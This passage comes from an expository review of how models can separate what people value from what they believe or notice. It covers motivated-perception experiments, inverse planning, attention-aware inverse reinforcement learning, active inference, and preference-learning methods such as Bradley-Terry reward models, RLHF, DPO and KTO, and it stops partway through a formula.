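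Gesiarz and colleagues suggest that biased perception, attention or memory might explain the drift. Misperception seems the least likely, since televisions and telephones on a conveyor belt are hard to confuse. The players more probably gave welcome items more weight, or remembered them better, when working out where they were. Either would be a bias in belief, which can arise even if everyone perceives the items the same way.

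*Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues, 2023) showed that the drift rate can't establish whether values change what people perceive. Participants saw a line for half a second and learned only after it vanished whether to judge it longer or shorter than a reference line, or to reproduce its length. The researchers biased one group with Müller-Lyer arrowheads, another with a heavier penalty for one kind of mistake, and a third by showing more lines of one kind. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations.

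| Source of bias | Effect on "longer or shorter" answers | Effect on reproduced length |
|---|---|---|
| Arrowheads | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| Unequal penalties | 1.08 | −0.12 |
| More lines of one kind | 0.79 | 0.15 |

The penalties had the largest effect on people's answers but no clear effect on the lengths they reproduced. In follow-up experiments, the researchers fitted drift-diffusion models to people's answers and reaction times. The penalties shifted both the drift rate and the starting point, and in one experiment they shifted the drift rate more than the illusion did. People can therefore have a biased drift rate even when their perception is normal.

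In *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026) asked people to reproduce the contrast of faint striped patches. People reproduced a patch with higher contrast when a small circle flashed near it just beforehand, drawing their attention to the spot. A heavy penalty for missing a patch made people more likely to reproduce one, but did not raise the contrast of the patches they reproduced. So a value that directs someone's attention could change how things look to them, though this experiment drew attention with a flash rather than with something people valued.

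### Four experiments on rewards and eye movements

Wolf and colleagues tried to separate looking, attending, interpreting and reporting in one series of experiments. In the first, 60 students moved their eyes towards a grey disc, which split into two during the movement. Each new disc showed visual noise for 0.3 seconds, and half of them also had a digit hidden in the noise. The students then said whether one of the discs had contained a digit. A correct "yes" earned them as many points as the digit, a correct "no" earned them 5, and a mistake lost them 5. One location mostly had digits above 5 and the other mostly had digits below 5, and the students knew which was which.

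Students were somewhat more willing to report a digit at the valuable location, and they looked slightly closer to it, by 0.3 degrees of visual angle when each disc was 3 degrees from the middle. Their sensitivity was also a little higher there (a d′ of 0.63 against 0.45), although the difference just missed statistical significance. Students who looked closer to the valuable location detected digits better there and worse at the other one. The difference in sensitivity disappeared once the researchers accounted for where students looked. A separate test found no difference in attention between the two locations, but it came before the discs appeared, so attention may have shifted afterwards.

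This experiment couldn't show whether the students saw more digits at the valuable location or only reported more. To find out, the researchers used a measure of perception that doesn't depend on what people say. They measured smooth pursuit, the eye movement that tracks a moving object. Pursuit tends to follow the motion a person perceives, even when this differs from the motion of the image on the retina.

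In the second experiment, 20 students followed two dots, one after the other, and said which had moved faster. At first no reward depended on their answers, and their pursuit and reports agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.95. Then the researchers paid half of the students 10 cents for correctly naming the first dot and 1 cent for correctly naming the second, and reversed the amounts for the other half.

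If the reward changed how fast a dot looked, it should bias both the reports and the eye movements. The researchers measured each bias as a shift in the speed at which the two dots counted as equally fast. The average shift was 1.75 in the reports. In the eye movements, it was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

The students' biased answers made financial sense. Wolf and colleagues note that accurate answers earned the most money, but a student can use that fact only when she can tell which dot was faster. Suppose she sees both dots accurately and thinks there is a 20% chance that the well-paid one was faster. Naming it earns her 2 cents on average, and naming the other earns 0.8 cents. She earns more on average by naming the well-paid dot whenever the chance that it was faster is above 1 in 11.

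The eye-movement result is less certain than it looks from the averages. With 20 students, the 95% confidence interval for the shift in pursuit runs from about −0.9 to 1.0, so the researchers could have missed a perceptual bias half as large as the bias in the reports. They chose their sample size after a two-person pilot in which the difference between reports and pursuit, measured in standard deviations, was about ten times as large as in the main study.

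If rewards don't change perception, Balcetis and Dunning's results still need an explanation. Wolf and colleagues propose that people who hope for different answers look at different parts of an ambiguous figure. In their third experiment, 16 students looked at four such figures, including the B-13 and the seal-donkey, and at pictures that blended a face with a house. They pressed a button whenever what they saw changed. Their gaze usually began to move about 0.3 seconds before the change, but less than 0.1 seconds before it for the B-13. When the researchers asked them to try to see a particular version, they looked at different places depending on the version, though the instructions hadn't mentioned their eyes.

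The fourth experiment tested whether gaze causes the change. The researchers told 24 students where to look and removed the picture if their eyes strayed. The students tended to see the image that matched where they were looking. When they looked between the eyes of the face, the face and the house looked equally strong in a blend that was 43% face. When they looked at a feature of the house, the blend had to be 49% face. The effect was clear for the B-13 and for a figure that can be seen as a young or an old woman, and weak for the duck-rabbit. It wasn't statistically significant for the seal-donkey, one of the figures previously used as evidence for motivated perception.

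The experiments make it plausible that values affect perception by changing where people look. But no single experiment tests every step from values to gaze to perception, because the third and fourth involved no rewards. A stronger test would repeat Balcetis and Dunning's study with the students' gaze fixed. If what they saw still depended on what they hoped to see, where they looked couldn't be the whole explanation. The participants were all students at one university, and only the first experiment had a preregistered plan, so it would also help to test more people, including non-students, and to preregister the study.

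### Where to put values in a model

These results suggest that modellers should put values in the parts of a model that govern looking and responding, and not in the part that turns light into a percept. Responding needs no new mechanism, because a planner can combine the probability of each answer, given the student's percept, with the reward for that answer if it is correct, as it does in the commuter's 2 − p × h.

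A model can also treat looking as an action, which a person chooses for what it is likely to reveal or simply because the view is pleasant. The model then has to update the person's beliefs using only what they looked at. Gesiarz's results suggest that values enter in a third way, by affecting how much weight people give to welcome evidence and how soon they stop collecting evidence.

What the commuter wants can affect p even if her values don't alter the percept itself. If the free coffee draws her eyes to the café window, she sees less of the ice and may underestimate the danger, just as if hope had made the ice look safer. The change would be hard to detect from her choices, since it would take thousands of mornings to tell a share of 90% from one of 88%. The two explanations still call for different remedies, because a bright marker on the ice would correct her estimate if she had been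 looking elsewhere but would help much less if she had been looking straight at the ice and seeing water.

### From dots to social situations

Wolf and colleagues extend their conclusion to football fans who disagree about whether a ball crossed the line. One fan may have watched the ball and the other the line, or both may have seen the same thing and shouted what they hoped was true. The extension is reasonable because the ball has a definite position and the fans' eye movements can be measured. An earlier study by the same researchers similarly found that people's motives influenced how they responded to crowds but not how they perceived them.

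Judging whether a colleague's remark was an insult is different from reproducing a length or following a moving dot. Two people can hear every word equally well and still disagree, because the judgement depends on what they remember about the colleague and what they think he intended. Critics of motivated perception can accept that wishes affect judgements like this, since their claim concerns only what people see. Gesiarz and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people need less proof for welcome conclusions about their health and about social interactions.

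A few cents for naming the right dot is also a poor stand-in for values such as loyalty or security. Wolf and colleagues asked participants why they were doing the task and found that the quality of their motives made no difference to what they saw or did. But 115 of the 120 participants gave mainly internal reasons, such as interest, so there was little variation to compare.

A model of a manager who wants her plan approved should therefore give her values more influence than the dot experiments suggest. She may look mostly at the colleagues who are nodding and stop asking for opinions after two of them agree. She may also take silence as consent, which is a matter of interpretation more than vision.

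## How can a model separate what people value from how they see a situation?

Anyone who watches the manager push her plan through might conclude that she doesn't care what her colleagues think, when she actually believes they agree with her. The commuter's walks are ambiguous in the same way. She thinks she has a 10% chance of slipping and would lose 10 units if she fell. Her neighbour, who walks the same way to work, thinks the chance is 1% but would lose 100 units. For both women p × h is 1, so each takes the short path on 73% of days.

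If the commuter and her neighbour both believe that sand halves their chance of slipping, both advantages rise to 1.5, so sand doesn't separate them. If the council instead puts up a sign that gives the risk as 5%, and both trust it, the commuter's advantage becomes 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, while her neighbour's becomes 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.

| | Believed risk | Harm from a fall | Short walks now | After sand | After the sign |
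|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | 10% | 10 | 73% | 82% | 82% |
| Neighbour | 1% | 100 | 73% | 82% | 5% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 5 | 73% | 82% | 82% |

Sand scales the risk a person already had in mind, whereas a trusted sign replaces it with a figure the modeller knows. The sceptic in the last row only partly trusts councils, so she moves two-thirds of the way from her own figure to the sign's. She ends up believing the risk is 10% and walks exactly as the commuter does. The modeller therefore also needs to know how people respond to new information.

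### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people make sense of each other's actions by running a planner in reverse, inferring what probably produced the actions. The idea is close to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but the psychologists wanted to explain how ordinary people work out each other's mental states.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, extended the method to beliefs and desires together. They give the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may want a book and wrongly think the library is open. He may be almost sure that it's closed but need the book so badly that he tries anyway. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he has probably come to use the night drop box. The observer has to weigh all these combinations:

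P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

Suppose the modeller considers only two pairs of numbers, the commuter's and her neighbour's, and thinks each equally likely to describe a woman seen at the fork. A hundred of her walks before the sign goes up leave the odds even, because both pairs predict the same walks. After the sign goes up, a single short walk raises the probability of the commuter's pair to about 95%, because that pair gives the walk a probability of 82% and the neighbour's gives it 5%.

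The inference is "joint" because learning about one quantity changes the estimate of the other. Before the sign, the modeller knows p × h quite well but doesn't know either factor separately. If the woman then mentions that she puts the risk at 1%, the modeller can conclude that h is 100 without seeing her take another step. Baker and colleagues stress that this is a claim about which conclusions people reach. People might reach them by guessing the desires first and then revising the beliefs.

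In their films of a student looking for lunch, his detour serves the same purpose as the sign. Onlookers know what the student can see from each spot, so they know when his beliefs should change. In the 2011 version, 16 people rated how much he liked each food truck and what he had expected to find behind the building. The model's estimates correlated with their average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. When the researchers removed the step from seeing to believing, so that the modelled student never revised his initial belief, the correlations fell to 0.61 and 0.39. Without that step, it is hard to explain why he would walk round a building, look at a truck and walk back. These figures exclude 24 of the 78 films, which stopped partway and confused many of the participants.

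Beliefs were harder to infer than desires. The researchers suggest this is because people's movements show what they want more directly than what they believe. When someone reaches for a glass, for example, we can see that she wants it, but not as easily what she thinks is in it.

An observer who already knows a person's desires can use the same model to infer what that person has seen. In a second experiment from 2017, participants watched a man search for lunch among three food carts that they couldn't see themselves. They knew that he liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. In one film he can see the north spot from the start. He walks until the west spot comes into view, then turns round and eats at the north one. Most people worked out that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart was in the west but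 closed. If the Afghani cart had been open, he would have stopped there, and if he had found the Colombian cart in the west, he would have gone on to look in the east.

Across 19 such films, the model's probabilities for the carts' positions correlated with people's at 0.91. The correlation was 0.63 for a version in which the man knew everything from the start, and 0.61 for a rule based only on his movements. Like the tennis study, the experiment assumes that values are known and uses behaviour to infer beliefs.

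### Planning with a simplified picture

Both versions of the student model leave out attention, except that the 2011 student sometimes misses things at random. What a real commuter misses may depend on what she is trying to do.

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, offer a theory of what people leave out. They call the simplified picture that a person plans with a construal. A construal c contains some of the causes and effects in a situation and omits the rest. Its worth, the "value of representation", is

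VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here π_c is the best plan for someone who takes the simplified picture to be the whole truth, and C(c) is the mental effort the picture requires, which Ho and colleagues set to the number of things in it. U(π_c) is how well the plan turns out in the real situation. For example, if someone leaves the sofa out of the picture when planning to drag a coffee table across the room, the plan may look good to them, but U(π_c) is lower if it makes them back into the sofa.

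Suppose considering the ice takes the commuter one unit of effort, and she otherwise plans perfectly. With a 10% risk and h = 10, she takes the short path whether or not she considers the ice, so considering it wastes effort. If h were 40, overlooking the ice would lead her onto the short path, worth 2 − 4 = −2. Considering it would lead her onto the gritted path, worth 0, or −1 after subtracting the effort. She should therefore consider the ice if she minds falling a great deal and ignore it if she doesn't. In this model, values can influence attention without distorting vision.

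Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes. In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven visible obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model was penalised one unit for each step and each obstacle it included, so including an obstacle was worthwhile only if leaving it out would waste more than one step. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model included.

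People may simply notice whatever obstacles are near their route, so a later set of mazes included obstacles that were far from the best route but mattered for finding it. Afterwards, 78 participants saw two obstacles and said which one they thought had been in the maze. The model helped predict how often they were right and how confident they felt.

Two control groups answered the same questions without having planned anything. One group of 88 looked at the mazes just as patterns, for as long as the original participants had looked before moving. Another 80 followed breadcrumbs along a route an earlier participant had taken. The model improved predictions of what the planners remembered, even after accounting for what these groups remembered. In another version of the experiment, people saw an obstacle only when they held the mouse over its position, and the model predicted which obstacles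 they uncovered and for how long.

The researchers also compared their model, value-guided construal, with ten alternatives, including distance from the route and the traces that an ordinary step-by-step search would leave in memory. On each of the nine measures, removing value-guided construal worsened the fit by the largest or second-largest amount of any predictor.

This is good evidence that people attend to what matters for their plans. It is weaker evidence for the paper's stronger claim, that people strike the *optimal* balance between simplicity and usefulness, because a theory can predict better than its rivals and still be inaccurate. Ho and colleagues also leave open how people find a good construal. Their model finds one by making a plan for each of the 128 possible sets of obstacles, which is far more work than planning once with all seven.

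Everyone in the mazes wanted to reach the goal in few steps, so the experiments studied attention with values held fixed. The researchers could also ask people what they had noticed, whereas a modeller with only a record of behaviour has to infer it.

### Inferring what a driver ignores

Suppose a fall is truly worth −40 units to the commuter, so h is 40. On mornings when she considers the ice, the short path is worth −2 to her and she takes it 12% of the time. On mornings when she doesn't think of the ice, the path seems to be worth 2 and she takes it 88% of the time. If she considers the ice on one morning in five, she takes the short path 73% of the time overall. Standard IRL would estimate h at 10, a quarter of the true figure, because it treats her inattention as a lack of concern about falling.

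Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, try to recover such lapses from behaviour. They start from value-guided construal and add habits of attention. A driver from North Dakota may have learned to look out for ice, and one from southern California may have learned to disregard it. The probability that someone plans with construal C is

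P(C) ∝ exp(VOR(C) + λ₁n₁(C) + λ₂n₂(C) + …)

where n₁(C) is the number of objects of the first kind in the construal, such as patches of ice, and λ₁ is the person's bias towards noticing them. A negative λ means that the person tends to overlook them.

For the commuter with h = 40, considering the ice cuts her average loss from about 1.8 units a day to 0.2, a gain of about 1.5 for an effort of 1. With no bias, she would therefore consider the ice on 63% of mornings. A λ of about −1.9 lowers that to one morning in five.

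The modeller sees actions and not construals, and so has to add up the ways in which each construal could have led to the trip:

P(trip | λ) = Σ P(C) × π_C(a₁ | s₁) × π_C(a₂ | s₂) × …

The sum runs over all construals, and π_C is the policy of someone who plans with construal C. The estimate of λ is the value that makes the observed trips most probable.

Banerjee and colleagues first tried this in a small grid world. A driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal, and loses a point or two for each move, 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice itself carries no penalty, but on each patch the car has a 40% chance of sliding to one side, perhaps into something else. In one scene with two patches of ice, a driver with full attention avoids both. A driver with a λ of −10 for ice crosses the first patch and avoids the second, and a driver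 with a λ of −100 crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver made 125 trips across 25 scenes. The method recovered the biases for ice and cones well but the bias for parked cars poorly. Drivers lose 100 points in a crash, so nearly any driver will plan around a parked car. If overlooking the car would lose the full 100, considering it is worth 99 after subtracting the effort, and still worth 49 with a bias of −50. Drivers with biases of −50 and 50 would then behave alike, so the modeller can't measure the bias, but it also does little harm.

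They then simulated 100 trips by an inattentive driver who tended to ignore ice, and tested whether standard IRL could explain the trips by adjusting the rewards. The IRL model was given the true rewards and could add a bonus for driving on ice, with a separate one for ice between cones. It could also adjust the discount rate and the amount of noise. Even so, it fitted badly. The inattentive driver crossed the two patches between the cones about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly crossed the first, drove more erratically, and sometimes never reached the goal.

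A reward bonus for ice is a poor way to represent a driver who overlooks it. A driver who enjoys ice still allows for the chance that the car will slide, whereas a driver who has left the ice out of the plan expects to go straight on. Banerjee and colleagues chose this scene to demonstrate the failure, and they allowed only two kinds of bonus. A reward function with a separate number for every move in every square could match the driver's habits more closely, but it would be useless in a scene with the ice somewhere else, where the habit of ignoring ice would still apply.

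The final experiment used a realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. A trained driving program simulated 215 drivers who each attended to only one other vehicle at a time and had different biases about which one. Twelve minutes of driving per driver was enough to recover the biases reliably.

The method inferred biases only for simulated drivers, whose behaviour came from the same model that was used for the inference. It doesn't allow for drivers losing and regaining interest in an object during a trip, as real drivers may. It also assumes that the rewards are known. A modeller who knows that the commuter's penalty for a fall is 40 units can work out λ from her 73%, but without the penalty the modeller again has one equation and two unknowns. Banerjee and colleagues leave the joint inference of rewards and attention to future work.

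### Going to the light

People also act to see better. If the commuter crosses to the lit side of the road before the fork, she may like walking under the lamps or want a good look at the ice.

Researchers who study movement call their version of this problem inverse optimal control. It is IRL with costs in place of rewards, usually applied to continuous movements such as reaching for a cup. The person's senses are noisy, so they act on an estimate of where their hand is. The experimenter can film the hand but can't see the estimate. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, treat the person's inference about their hand and the experimenter's inference about the person's estimate as separate problems. Their method keeps a probability distribution over what the person currently believes and updates it at each moment of the film.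 From this it infers the person's costs, but in their tests it takes the amount of noise in the senses as given.

Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, infer the noise as well. One of their tests takes place in a room with a light at horizontal position 5. An agent has to finish at a target some way from the light, and it senses its own position with an error that grows with its distance from the light:

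sensed position = true position + σ × |x − 5| × random noise

The agent incurs penalties for missing the target and for effort, and it may also incur a penalty of c × (x − 5)² at every step, which represents a liking for the light. Either a large σ or a large c can send the agent to the light first.

The method recovered values close to the true ones from 100 simulated trips by an agent with σ = 0.2 and no liking for light. An older method, which didn't model what the agent could sense, could explain the agent's detour only as a liking for the light side of the room. Timing presumably separates the two explanations, since an agent that wants information can leave the light once it knows its own position, while one that likes the light loses reward with every step away from it.

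Straub and colleagues also compared the methods on four other tasks. For each task, they simulated agents with 100 different combinations of costs and noise, and measured how far the estimates were from the true values.

| Task | Typical error, new method | Typical error, older method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
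| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

Here too, the data came from the kind of agent the method assumes. The modeller has to specify in advance how the senses work, for example that errors grow with distance from the light, leaving only a few numbers to estimate. The researchers warn that with many unknown numbers, different combinations would start to fit the data equally well.

### When the person saw more than the record

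Sometimes the person being modelled has information that the modeller lacks. Benac and colleagues describe doctors who give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the hospital's records omit blood pressure, standard IRL infers that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. In other cases the person lacks information, as when people judge an AI's work after seeing only part of it.

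Nobody can recover the missing readings from such records, so Benac and colleagues ask how much must be missing if the doctors made good decisions. Their method first fits one reward function to everybody's decisions, using only what is in the records. It then keeps that function fixed and gives each patient an adjustment, z, which can raise or lower the reward for a treatment in some situations. The method looks for the smallest adjustments that make the decisions look nearly optimal. The average size of these adjustments measures how much information the records may lack.

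In simulations where the answer was known, the measure was larger when more hidden facts guided the agents' choices, as it should be. Agents walked through a space and turned left or right at a junction according to a hidden fact. Standard IRL predicted 68% of their moves near the junction, and the adjustments raised this to over 99%, with an average size of 1.2. The size was 1.1 when the same hidden fact governed two junctions, and 2.7 when each junction had its own.

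The researchers also applied the method to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure.

| What the model could see | Decisions matched by standard IRL | Matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.7 |
| Time and some uninformative measurements | 55% | 91% | 13.6 |
| All recorded measurements | 63% | 89% | 5.6 |

The rise to about 90% means little, because the method fits each adjustment to the same decisions it then explains. The last column is more informative. Useful measurements shrank the adjustments by more than half and useless ones hardly changed them, as one would expect if the size of the adjustments reflects what the doctors knew. But the method also counts every mistake doctors make as missing information. The remaining 5.6 could reflect things doctors noticed at the bedside, errors, or differences in what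 they were trying to achieve. To find out, someone would have to record more of what the doctors see.

### Preferences as expectations

The models described so far represent what a person wants separately from what they expect. Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and many collaborators, describes both as probabilities. An agent's model of the world makes some sensations more likely than others, and the surprise of a sensation o is −ln P(o). The agent keeps surprise low by revising its beliefs about the world and by acting to bring about the sensations it expects.

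Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* that they "do not need to invoke the notion of reward, value or utility". They simulated an agent whose model predicted that it would travel along a looping, butterfly-shaped path. Without action, the agent would have come to rest. It moved along the path because this removed the gap between the motion it predicted and the motion it sensed, and it kept to the path even when a force pushed it.

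Friston and colleagues report that people who first hear the theory tend to object that a creature avoiding surprise should find a dark room and stay there. They reply that creatures do this when they go to bed, but eventually get thirsty and hungry, and that these states are surprising for creatures of their kind. This reply works only if the creature's model assigns thirst a low probability even after days without water, when any sensible forecast would make it nearly certain.

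The later theory is explicit about this. In Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, preferences are "simply outcomes that an agent or phenotype expects to encounter", and the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability under those preferences:

U(o) = ln P(o)

To put the commuter example in these terms, we raise e to the power of each utility and divide by the sum of the results. Her utility is 2 for an early, safe arrival, 0 for a later arrival by the gritted path, and 2 − 10 = −8 for a fall on the short path.

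| Outcome | Utility | Probability that encodes her preference | Her forecast if she takes the short path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and unhurt | 2 | 88% | 90% |
| Later and unhurt | 0 | 12% | 0% |
| A fall | −8 | 0.004% | 10% |

The model now contains two probabilities of a fall, 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 10, one for her preference and one for her forecast. The council's sign should change only her forecast. If she slipped five times in a fortnight, she ought to raise the forecast again, but a model that also raised the preference probability would make falling more desirable to her. Valuing and expecting therefore remain distinct even when both are written as probabilities. A modeller who watches her walks has to infer both her preference and her forecast, so the commuter and her neighbour are as hard to tell apart as before.

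Still, the theory changes more than the vocabulary, because it makes a different prediction about curiosity. The student who looked behind the building sought information only because it might get him a better lunch. In active inference, an agent scores each course of action by its expected utility plus its "epistemic value", the amount the agent expects to learn. The 2016 paper gives the example of an owl that flies overhead to locate a mouse before attacking.

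If we treat whether the commuter will slip today as a hidden fact that the icy walk reveals, the epistemic value of that walk is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33

She learns nothing about it from the gritted path, so the short path's advantage rises from 1 to 1.33, and she takes the short path 79% of the time instead of 73%. A modeller who believed the theory and saw her take it 73% of the time would infer that avoiding a fall is worth about 13 units to her, not 10.

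One could test active inference against an ordinary reward function by offering people two equally good options, one of which also tells them something they can't use. An ordinary reward function predicts that people will have no preference, unless the modeller adds a reward for learning and estimates its size from the data. Active inference fixes the size of that reward in advance because it measures utility and information in the same units, so it is easier to prove wrong.

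## What do preference models learn from people's comparisons?

A modeller can learn about someone's preferences by asking them to choose between two options, without filming their movements or having a theory of how they plan a route. Developers of AI systems use such comparisons to teach a system what people want when nobody can write down a reward function or demonstrate the task. They train a preference model, which predicts which of two options people will prefer. The model usually gives each option a score, which doesn't necessarily measure what people value.

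### From comparisons to scores

Most preference models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is softmax choice between two options, with β set to 1 and scores in place of utilities. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, A's score is 1 higher than B's. If they also choose B over C 73% of the time, A's score is 2 higher than C's, and the model predicts that they will choose A over C 88% of the time.

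That prediction can fail because people's choices can be circular, like those the priority heuristic produces between gambles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the ways people's choices violate the model. If people chose C over A 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model would fit best by giving all three options the same score and predicting 50% for every pair.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

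loss = −Σ log P(chosen option over rejected option)

Each comparison raises the chosen option's score relative to the other's, in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model assigned to that choice. A choice assigned a probability of 5% therefore has 19 times the effect of one assigned 95%. A neural network computes the scores, so it can also score options nobody has compared.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to train agents in Atari games and robot simulations. Three processes ran side by side:

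1. The agent acted, and learned by trial and error to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better.
3. A network adjusted its reward function to fit all the comparisons so far, taking a clip's score to be the sum of the rewards in it.

Contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the model never predicts more than a 95% chance that someone will prefer a given clip. They counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that people said they couldn't compare. Discarding those pairs makes the model easier to fit, but it also removes evidence that a single scale might not describe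 what people want.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to language models. People compare two replies to a prompt, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the language model then learns to write replies that score highly. To stop it from drifting into strange text, developers subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. With τ as the weight of the penalty, the best policy is

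π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y) / τ)

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gave to reply y. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, turns this equation round. It takes τ log(π(y) / π₀(y)) as the score and puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), many proofs show that fitting the model recovers the true scores if people's choices follow it. For their choices to follow it, everyone must share one utility function, make softmax errors, and see everything that matters about both options. When the options are stretches of behaviour, people must also judge them by the quantity the modeller has in mind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the model a local approximation and says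 that it "does not claim that human values are literally scalar". The approximation fails in different ways depending on which assumption is false.

### Judging outcomes or decisions

Suppose the commuter gets a reward of −1 for every minute she spends getting to work. Two clips each show her walking for two minutes, towards the office in the first and away from it in the second. Almost anyone would prefer the first clip, but a model based on summed reward predicts that people will be evenly split, because the rewards in each clip add up to −2.

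Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge clips by regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. For a clip σ,

regret(σ) = Σ (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a))

The sum runs over the steps in the clip. V\*(s) is the most the agent could expect to earn from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the most it could expect after taking action a there. The clip with less regret is more likely to win:

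P(σ₁ over σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))))

If each action has only one possible outcome, the regret of a clip simplifies to V\*(start) − (summed reward + V\*(end)). Say the commuter starts ten minutes from work. Walking towards work has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0, and walking away has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the clip of the commuter walking towards work.

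The two models also differ when luck affects the outcome. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket rates very highly under the summed-reward model but poorly under the regret model, because buying the ticket was a bad bet.

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep and pays a small amount for each move. Participants then compared pairs of short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

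| Model | Average loss (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicts people's preferences better than the summed-reward model, though neither predicts them well. Because the participants knew the rewards, the study tested only how people turn rewards into preferences. The regret model also needed fewer comparisons to learn a reward function that produced near-perfect driving. With enough data, both models learned one, but the researchers had collected part of the data solely to help the summed-reward model. Without that part, the summed-reward model did worse than random driving.

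With summed reward, comparisons between clips of equal length may also fail to show which behaviour is best, however many we collect. If we add 2 units to the commuter's reward for every minute, she gains 1 unit a minute by walking, so her best plan is never to arrive. But both clips in each comparison gain the same amount, so the predicted preferences don't change, and the comparisons can't show whether she wants to reach the office or walk for ever. Knox and colleagues prove that preferences based on regret do determine which policies are best, provided that people recognise good decisions, which is hard when they judge work outside their expertise.

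Applying the wrong model to people's answers can also produce a score that doesn't carry over to new situations. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the developer treats the learned score as reward. The fitted "reward" then measures how far each action falls short of the best one. Like the reward function that only restated the commuter's policy, it includes the old risk of slipping, so it would keep favouring the short path however dangerous the ice became.

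Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people form preferences instead of changing the model. When the screen showed each clip's summed reward or regret, participants' preferences followed that measure more closely. Teaching people to calculate one of the two also worked, with ten people in each group. In a new game, training in summed reward still had an effect but training in regret had none, perhaps because working out regret had tired people. Even so, untrained people's preferences fitted the regret model better than trained people's preferences fitted the summed-reward model.

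Changing only the question had small effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making didn't move them significantly towards regret.

People trained in the summed-reward model followed it more closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers did comparatively poorly, which the researchers attribute to the model's identifiability problems. The training was meant to change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying rewards. The experiments used a game whose rewards the participants had just been taught, so the experimenters knew what those rewards were. With people's own values, it would be hard to check whether the training had changed how they answer or what they want.

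The distinction matters less for an ordinary chatbot, because the two models make the same predictions when a single reply counts as one step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter more when people judge language models on long tasks, where a good decision can lead to a bad outcome.

### Gains, losses and single ratings

In the Bradley-Terry model only the gap between two scores counts. Prospect theory, by contrast, holds that people judge an outcome z against a reference point z₀ and that losses weigh more than gains. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that for a typical person

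v(z) = (z − z₀)^0.88 for gains

v(z) = −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88 for losses

Gaining £100 then has a value of about 58, and losing £100 has a value of about −129, so most people would refuse to bet £100 on a fair coin toss.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a training method on this theory, named Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation. It doesn't need pairs, only replies that someone has marked as good or bad. The "outcome" is how much more probable the trained model makes a reply than the original model did:

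r(y) = log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the model's own replies. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and k setting the steepness of the curve, each reply has the value

λ_good × σ(k(r − z₀)) if it is marked good

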